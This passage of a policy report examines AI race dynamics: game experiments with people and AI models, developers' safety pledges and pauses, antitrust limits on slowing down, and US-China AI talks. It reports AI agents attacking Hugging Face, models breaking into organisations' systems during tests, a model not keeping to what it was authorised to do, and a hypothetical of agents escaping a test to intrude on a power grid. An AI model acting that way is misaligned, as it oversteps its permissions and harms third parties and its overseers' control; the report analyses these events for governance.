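The stakes were also tiny. The prize of 100 units was worth £2, and nobody could earn a bonus of more than £5. The directors of an AI company might think harder about a risk that could destroy it, though they would have far more to gain from winning. The players had two minutes for each move and no way to make an agreement, whereas boards and governments can discuss a decision for weeks, take advice and negotiate with their rivals.

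The most important difference from the dangers in this report's earlier models is that the risk was private. A player who lost the race was safe, so losing on purpose could be the better choice. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent and a rival always plays unsafe. A player who also always plays unsafe ties with the rival and can expect about 7 units. A player who starts with one safe move and then copies the rival stays half a step behind, faces no risk, and can expect about 17 units. In a shared disaster, losing would not protect a player, but other people would bear part of the harm, so a reckless player would have less reason to stop. Real rivals could therefore be more careful or less careful than these players.

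The tendency to match a rival's move is the finding most likely to generalize, since people often do the same in experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If developers' boards also behave this way, one developer's visible shortcut could lead others to take shortcuts too, but testing this would require evidence about real boards.

### Seven AI models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran seven AI models through the same two-player race, with each model playing against itself. Fernández Domingos and Han were among the researchers, so this is not an independent check of their work. The models differed widely in how often they played unsafe in the first five rounds:

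| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but it didn't play like most people. When the researchers grouped similar races, they found eleven common patterns, all of which occurred among the human players. About one person in six fitted none of these patterns, compared with more than half of GPT-5.4-nano's games.

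GPT-5-nano and Claude Sonnet 5 mostly played safe. The researchers could predict Sonnet 5's choices well, mainly from its rival's last move. The same method failed to identify GPT-5-nano's few unsafe moves, which the model made at about the same rate whether the maximum risk was 10 or 90 percent. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe 33 percent of the time on average, but it switched abruptly from doing so almost every time at the lowest risk to almost never at the highest.

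An updated version of the evolutionary model also predicts an abrupt switch from unsafe to safe play as the maximum risk rises. If players strongly favour whichever strategy earns most, the predicted rate of unsafe play is 99 percent at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 98 percent at a risk of 60 percent, and 2 percent at a risk of 90 percent. People's behaviour was far from these predictions. The model can roughly match it only if players copy success weakly and often change strategy at random.

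It isn't clear how well the seven AI models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their main comprehension test on a different and much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time and always gave the correct payoff for a single round. But it worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time, and the expected payoff only 17 percent of the time. A model can therefore recite the rules and make moves that look sensible without keeping track of the race. The seven models may have done better.

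Small changes in wording also mattered. In one test with the Qwen model, the researchers presented the game through several stories and replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. The choice of story affected the model's moves when P stood for safe but not when Q did, although the game was the same. The model had failed a comprehension test for this version too, so its moves are poor evidence of strategy.

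Pham and colleagues told some models how cautious or risk-loving their company's executive was, which had a much larger effect. Unsafe play was between 51 and 98 percentage points higher with the most risk-loving description than with the most cautious one, depending on the model. Someone who used these models to simulate a board could get almost any level of recklessness by changing the description. The researchers also ran races with three to five players, but adding players also changed the payoffs and the prompt, so these races don't test whether having more players is more dangerous.

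### One decision in a larger set of dilemmas

GT-HARMBENCH, the collection of AI risks written up as games, covers more kinds of dilemma, but each involves only one decision. Cobben and colleagues had GPT-5.1 turn the 604 strategic risks into 1,816 scenarios. They used the same model to remove those that were unrealistic or didn't fit the intended game, which left 1,535. As a check, two people sorted 30 scenarios by type of game and agreed on 26.

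The researchers gave the scenarios to 15 AI models and counted how often each chose the action that would bring the players the highest combined payoff. The models failed to do so in 39 percent of cases. Their success depended heavily on the game:

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 92% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% | 85% |
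| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 77% | 57% |

Defecting is the self-interested choice in the prisoner's dilemma, so a model can understand the game and still score low. Gemini 3 Flash chose roughly as a selfish but trusting player would, defecting in most prisoner's dilemmas and cooperating in most stag hunts. The low scores in the stag hunt are more worrying for anyone who hopes that the AI race is a trust dilemma, because mutual restraint is stable in that game.

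These results are weak evidence of how governments would decide, but they matter if officials ask AI models for advice. In the scenario about autonomous strike drones, Claude 4.5 Opus chose to limit the weapons and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate, so the advice a defence minister received could depend on which company's product the ministry had bought. The advice could also change with the next version of a model. Providers had withdrawn Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro before the researchers could repeat their tests.

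Cobben and colleagues also changed the games to make cooperation easier. Mediation worked best, and the changes improved results by up to 31 percent.

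## What have AI developers agreed with one another, and have they kept to it?

Players in the games above choose between holding back and racing, but real developers have mostly promised something easier than holding back, such as publishing their safety rules or letting outsiders examine their models. By early December 2026, no group of them had announced an agreement to slow down together, although a lawsuit claims that four companies made one.

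| Commitment | What companies promised | Does it depend on rivals? | Who checks? | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | To share safety research and, since 2025, information about threats | No | The members | Other members' trust |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | To publish limits on risk, and to stop if a model can't stay within them | No | Each company | Public criticism |
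| Anthropic's revised policy, February 2026 | To pause for safety only if it has a significant lead | Yes | Anthropic, with some outside reviews | Public criticism |
| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | To give outsiders the kind of access employees have | No | The evaluators | A critical public report |
| White House accord, September 2026 | To set up internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | No | An auditor that each company hires | No stated penalty |
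| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | To start training its next model at least six weeks late | No | Anthropic | Possible claims by investors |

### Sharing findings and publishing limits

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The members fund safety research and compare methods of testing models. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all members had agreed to tell one another about threats, worrying capabilities and weaknesses in their models. They share this information privately, so outsiders can't tell whether a member withholds any.

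At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, stating which risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below that level. As written, the promise applies whatever rivals do, but each company sets its own limit and judges whether a model has reached it, so a developer in a hurry can set a lenient one.

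Two disputes in 2025 were about when companies published safety documents, not a refusal to stop. xAI published a draft framework just before the Paris summit and promised a final version within three months, but took about six. In August, *Time* reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was honouring them. Nobody had the authority to decide who was right, and neither company was penalised.

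### A pledge to pause, with conditions

Anthropic had made a stronger promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training if its safeguards weren't ready for a more capable model, whatever other developers did. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

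The models described earlier offer some support for this change, since a developer that stops while equally advanced rivals carry on falls behind without making the frontier safer. But the pressure to neglect safety is usually greatest in a close race, and the new policy allows Anthropic to continue in one. Anthropic changed its policy openly, and any developer can likewise change a promise that it alone controls.

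In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that the participants could verify (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by Tech Trenches, objects that Anthropic never has to keep a pledge that applies only if every rival joins, because one of them will always refuse. The objection is weaker if the pledge depends only on the few rivals close to the frontier, though somebody still has to arrange for them all to stop together.

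### Evaluators inside the company

An open letter in July 2026 was titled "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September, Amodei (2026) used the phrase for a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each leading developer would admit a permanent team of outside evaluators to report incidents and check whether it kept its safety commitments. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first step regardless of what others did.

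OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised to admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That part of the plan takes the least time. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the essay but doubted that research would slow. He thought companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

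Amodei thinks such matching is common. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think it will help them get hired. The mechanism also works only for precautions that recruits can see and care about.

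The terms of outside evaluation have improved. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, disclosed in June that it had needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff for what it published about GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legal advice and some details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

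UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access that Anthropic gives outside evaluators, with METR alone at the top. SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, does narrower reviews at the lowest level and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that even METR is too small and too close to the industry to check Anthropic effectively. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The more serious weakness is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Amodei compares the evaluators to the officials whom regulators place inside large banks, but those officials have legal authority, while METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot order it to do anything.

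Money may compromise the independence of other evaluators, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists among the qualities an evaluator needs. An opinion article in The American Conservative, *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, puts Anthropic's contract with the consulting firm Accenture at $1 billion over five years. That would be roughly 0.3 percent of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. The firm as a whole could afford to lose the contract, but the team that works on it might feel that it could not.

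### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the process.

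None of this limits how fast a company develops AI. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, counts 308 words in the accord, which uses "should" throughout and sets no deadlines or penalties. It also argues that every leading developer already had safety teams, outside evaluations and some board oversight. If so, the companies could sign without changing much.

The deadlines came later, after a meeting on 3 December. The White House then said the companies would form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. Outsiders will be able to see whether each company has hired an auditor, but each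 company writes its own standards.

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can act against a company that deceives the public about its practices. It was already investigating how several AI companies contain their systems and what they disclose. Anthropic also became a listed company in November, so investors may be able to sue if it misled them about its safety measures. These laws punish deception, so a company can avoid liability by promising less.

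### What developers held back in 2026

The first pauses came after accidents in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems during tests. Both companies then suspended some of their training. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for models it was preparing to release. That pause lasted two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

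OpenAI stopped again in September after further incidents with its agents. This time, the Associated Press reported, it paused training of its latest models and promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

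Anthropic then announced a delay that it did not attribute to any accident. On 30 November, Amodei wrote that the company had moved its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it was also moving more than 100 technical staff to projects such as alignment. *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* (Sambad English) reports that it had also postponed the general release of some advanced models, and would extend the training delay if its safety work was not good enough by January. Smaller research projects continued.

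Anthropic also began a waiting period, which Gangwar (2026) describes in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

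Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a two-week waiting period absurdly short. He imagines that six more generations of models might be enough to reach dangerous capabilities. Six two-week periods would add 84 days, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would add about 12 to 18 months. The true delay would be smaller in both cases, because developers could keep using older models for the same research.

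### Room for caution, or only for repairs?

OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence that a developer would hold back without an accident. A company whose agents have just attacked someone has a fault to repair and investigators to satisfy, so it might pause even if it cared only about its business. The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence because OpenAI found the problem in its own tests, before the public could use the model. But it is still limited evidence, because the earlier incidents had made another failure more damaging to OpenAI, and the company already had a new model to sell, GPT-6 Astra, released only weeks before.

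The best example of caution before the summer's accidents is Anthropic's delay in releasing its Mythos model. In October, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches quotes him. If his own account, written months later, is accurate, a leading developer was able to delay a product for four months despite competition.

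Outsiders can't easily check the delay announced in November either. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. However, Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed on 26 October. A false statement there could expose it to legal claims, so the delay was probably real. The company included the delay among the risks to its business, which suggests it expected some cost.

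It is unclear how much the delay set Anthropic back. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). For a developer three months ahead, six weeks is half the lead. But Anthropic released new versions of two models on 9 November, so it still had recent products to sell. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines. Index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors reward caution.

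Competitors did not obviously follow. By Freedom Bunker's count, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Releases are a poor measure of how fast a company trains its next model, and Google may have taken precautions that it didn't announce. Still, the public record of 2026 contains delays of weeks or months, mostly by companies near the front, but no case in which a developer knowingly let a rival overtake it for safety. A longer delay would probably require several developers to slow down together, and competition law makes that risky.

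### When restraint becomes a cartel

Competition law treats an agreement to share safety findings very differently from an agreement to delay more capable models, even if both make people safer. Suppose two developers discover that the same trick makes both their models give instructions for building a weapon. They share the finding, and each decides for itself how to fix its model. Suppose instead that they agree not to train a more capable model for six months. Customers then wait longer for a better product than they would if the developers competed, and neither developer has to fear losing customers to the other in the meantime.

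In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight for companies considering a joint slowdown, explains the two ways courts decide whether an agreement does so. Some agreements are illegal *per se*, which means courts condemn them without examining their effects. These include agreements to fix prices and agreements to limit output that serve no other purpose. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

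Courts could treat a promise to slow down as a limit on output, and a good motive would probably not make it legal under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, which the association defended by saying that low prices would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. Developers who defended a slowdown by saying that competition makes AI dangerous would be making a similar argument.

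The form of the agreement therefore matters. Holland & Knight contrast a collective promise to slow down with joint investment in safety research that lets each company set its own timetable. Amodei's second step could fall between the two. For example, developers could agree that any model able to break into computer systems by itself must pass certain safety tests before anyone develops it further. This resembles an ordinary technical standard, but a court might see it as a disguised limit on output if the tests were so hard that nobody could pass them for a year.

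*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, shows how the legal risk varies with the design. If one developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer and others would pause similar work. In the mildest version, the others pause only in response to public pressure. In another, developers agree in advance to pause. In a third, one auditor tests all their models, and they all pause if any model fails. In the last, the law requires the tests and pauses. Competition law is the main worry for the versions that rest on an agreement between rivals.

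Copying a rival's decision is legal, provided there is no agreement to do so. If Google had read about Anthropic's delay and independently decided to delay its own model, neither company would have broken Section 1. The truces in Fudenberg and Koh's models could work this way, since each firm only has to see what the other does and respond. But limits on what the firms may discuss make it harder for each to know what would count as a breach.

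In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that now includes xAI, claiming that they had illegally agreed to slow AI development. The case will test where copying ends and agreement begins. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (AP, 2026) reports the claim that the alleged agreement could harm paying subscribers. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had responded that OpenAI would not wait for one.

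The consumers will have to prove an agreement, not just similar opinions. That may be difficult, especially if the companies kept releasing models at their usual rate. But American law lets successful plaintiffs recover three times their losses, so even a doubtful claim gives company lawyers a reason to discourage such conversations.

### The European rule

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is more explicit, and its list of forbidden agreements includes those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". Fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. The rule applies to agreements that affect competition in the EU, wherever the companies are based.

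In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete in cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. All three had technology that could do this. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the others. The Commission accepted other parts of their cooperation, including common quality standards for the cleaning fluid. The case confirms that companies can form a cartel without fixing prices, but it differs from an agreement to pace AI development, which would hold back a danger rather than a safety improvement.

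European law also offers a defence if the companies can show that their agreement brings technical or economic progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction is indispensable, and that enough competition remains. In 1999 the Commission used this exception to let manufacturers agree to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient washing machines. It counted the benefits to the environment as well as buyers' savings on electricity.

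AI developers could try the same argument, but the benefits of their agreement would be much harder to measure than the electricity saved by an efficient washing machine, which the Commission could calculate. Nobody can calculate how much a six-month delay reduces the risk of a catastrophe. The companies would also have to explain why each of them couldn't be careful alone. Evidence that competition leads them to neglect safety would help them do that.

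### Exemptions, meetings and letters

AI companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). The title quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who suspects that established companies want to keep out competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. An act of Congress would give the companies the most complete protection, because it could stop private lawsuits as well as government ones.

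The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already offers partial protection from antitrust liability, according to Holland & Knight. It guarantees that courts will judge joint research projects by the rule of reason, and participants who notify the government pay only for the actual harm they cause, not three times as much. The Act fits joint research on alignment better than a promise to stop training.

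Officials argue that cooperation on safety needs no antitrust exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that if any leading AI developer wanted to discuss a concern, "they would get a meeting." Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports his remark and describes how a company can submit its plan to the department and receive a business review letter stating whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The department was also reportedly considering new guidance.

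Woodward mentioned as a possible model a 2014 policy statement that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. But Mondaq notes that the statement covers threats and weaknesses and does not settle whether rivals may coordinate their pace or release dates. A business review letter from the Justice Department could address such a plan, but it would not bind private plaintiffs, and the department could later change its position.

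Amodei's September essay also mentions government mediation, but the presence of officials does not by itself make an agreement legal. In a 1940 case, American oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to raise petrol prices. The Supreme Court said that even tacit approval by officials would not have given the companies immunity, so AI developers could not rely on an informal conversation at the White House either.

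Under the Defense Production Act, a president who finds a threat to national defence can bring companies together to make voluntary agreements, and companies that follow an approved agreement gain a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate the supply of medical equipment. Using it to slow AI would require a president who wanted a slowdown, and Trump rejected the idea in September.

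Legislation that applied to every leading developer would avoid the problem. Under Amodei's November proposal, regulators could block the training or release of dangerous models, and a waiting period would apply to all these companies. They would then slow down because the law required it, without having to agree among themselves. American antitrust law lets competitors campaign together for such a law, even if it would reduce competition between them.

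## What have the United States, China and other states agreed?

An American law of that kind would not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba. Limits on every developer near the frontier would need an understanding between the United States and China. So far, the two governments have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. The American side says they also agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions. According to reports published by early December 2026, none of these measures limits how capable a system either country may build, or how quickly.

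### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Joe Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting. The promise required little of the United States, which had already adopted the same policy in its 2022 review of nuclear strategy. Neither side offered the other a way to check that it was keeping the promise.

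Donald Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. Their first meeting, in Beijing in May, produced little on AI that was made public. In July a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said that China was willing to carry out the "important consensus" the two leaders had reached on the subject, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus* (2026). The report doesn't describe the consensus, which may have been no more than a decision to keep talking.

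The September meeting in Washington produced more. In talks shortly before it, the US proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Roytburg (2026) writes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, although the Geneva talks came earlier. Trump played down the subject on 24 September, saying that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

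The White House nevertheless announced two measures at the end of the visit: a U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the dialogue need not concern systems that surpass people. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the announcement did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

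*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported that both governments confirmed the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications. In China's account, which had a different emphasis, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *'Always under human control'*). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, later presented this as something the two leaders had agreed, according to *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (The New Indian Express, 2026). Two countries racing each other can work together on misuse because neither wants a criminal gang to have a powerful model, and neither has to slow down to prevent it.

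### What each side says happened in Shenzhen

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the September talks on the channel. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to use the third meeting to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology subject to human judgment. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

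Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a group of 21 economies. China published its account the same day. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says both countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their whole relationship, but Xinhua doesn't report what the plan will contain on AI.

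The White House had still not published its own account a day later, so the American version comes from what officials said after they returned. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. On the same day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", which he had opposed for months. He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

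The table compares what the two sides have reported since 2024.

| Measure | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Dialogue on AI (September 2026) | New dialogue, next exchange by November | Existing dialogue to continue |
| Channel for incidents (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Joint prevention of misuse and abuse (September) | Not among the reported outcomes | Agreed, according to Wang Yi |
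| Exchange of testing practice (November) | Expected by Bessent beforehand | Not mentioned |
| Human involvement in military decisions (November) | Agreed, according to Bessent | Not mentioned; Xi called for human control of AI in general |
| "Joint guardrails" (November) | Agreed, according to Trump | Not mentioned |

Bessent may be right despite China's silence. Governments leave things out of these accounts for many reasons, and Xi's call for human control is at least compatible with a military rule. But China can easily disown a promise that only the United States has described. The Chinese account of Trump's words has the same weakness. It says he welcomed cooperation on super intelligence, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan*.

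Bessent also gave two versions of the military rule, both quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first was that people should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. The second was that no major military operation should begin without a human being. These are very different rules. Suppose a general approves an attack on an airfield and sends 200 drones that choose their own targets when they arrive. The attack satisfies the second rule because a person launched it, but it breaks the first unless somebody also approves each target. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained which operations count as major, how much human involvement is enough or how anyone would monitor compliance.

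Even the stricter rule would govern only the use of AI in war, so both countries could obey it and still race to build the most capable system.

### The chip rule

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced American chips. Earlier controls covered shipments of chips, so a Chinese developer that couldn't buy the best Nvidia processors could still use them remotely, for example in a Malaysian data centre. The new rule is meant to close this gap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

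Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide more than a set amount of computing to a Chinese company. The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, and the limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s.

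That is enough for serious work but not to compete with the leading developers. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, in roughly two months on 2,048 chips of about the same speed. The same training would take more than five months on 750 chips, and the leading models of 2026 need far more computing power.

The rule can also apply to chips already in a data centre if the centre starts serving Chinese customers above the limit. Operators already doing so have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that somebody will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction.

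According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting, so Bessent's department was restricting China's access to computing power while he was negotiating with China about AI safety. He saw no contradiction. He thought American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he said people were already using in cyberattacks.

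China's commerce ministry replied that the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). It did not specify the countermeasures, but they could include export limits on minerals. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* notes that China's suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire. An economist quoted there, Alicia Garcia Herrero, thought China should hold off on new rare earth controls because they would wreck a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027.

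The United States still lets Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips with a licence, though Bessent said they had ordered few. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips". He said he could accept selling none, but that China would then make its own.

### Neither side offers to slow down

American companies and officials also accuse Chinese developers of copying American models through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this. The accusation complicates cooperation on safety, because officials who believe it may see any exchange of technical detail as another way for China to catch up.

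Trump's position is unclear. According to Interfax-Ukraine, he told the APEC summit that he opposed "globalist" regulation and anything else that might restrain AI, but conceded that some bad elements needed careful handling. He announced joint guardrails almost immediately afterwards. The two statements are compatible if the guardrails won't restrain anything, or if he objects only to international bodies and would accept a private arrangement with Xi. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had made a similar distinction in September, when he supported talks with China but said that they must not "drift toward global governance".

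China expresses more support for international rules, but it hasn't offered to slow down either. In September and November, Xi reportedly called for safety, human control and the prevention of misuse, but a country can promise all of these while developing AI as fast as it can. If Trump's account in September was accurate, Beijing also preferred not to interfere with the technology.

Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, who thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage risks together while the United States keeps its advantage. The record of November fits his description. Such an arrangement suits dangers that a government can reduce without slowing AI development, such as a terrorist's access to a model. It does much less to stop developers from cutting their testing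 short because a rival is close behind, and the chip rule gives Chinese developers no reason to be more patient.

### What a channel can do without a limit

A channel for incidents could still prevent retaliation or war. Suppose an American company's agents escape from a test and break into the network of a Chinese electricity supplier. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American servers and couldn't tell whether it was an accident or an attack. The United States could use the channel to tell them which company was responsible and how the agents got in. The officials might not believe it was an accident, but the technical details would still help Chinese engineers stop the intrusion.

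The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link between their capitals in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other at once of any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation, so officials knew what they had to report. The announcement of September 2026 does not specify what officials must report. An American official who learned of escaped agents would therefore have to decide under pressure whether to tell China. The official would also depend on the company to disclose the escape in the first place.

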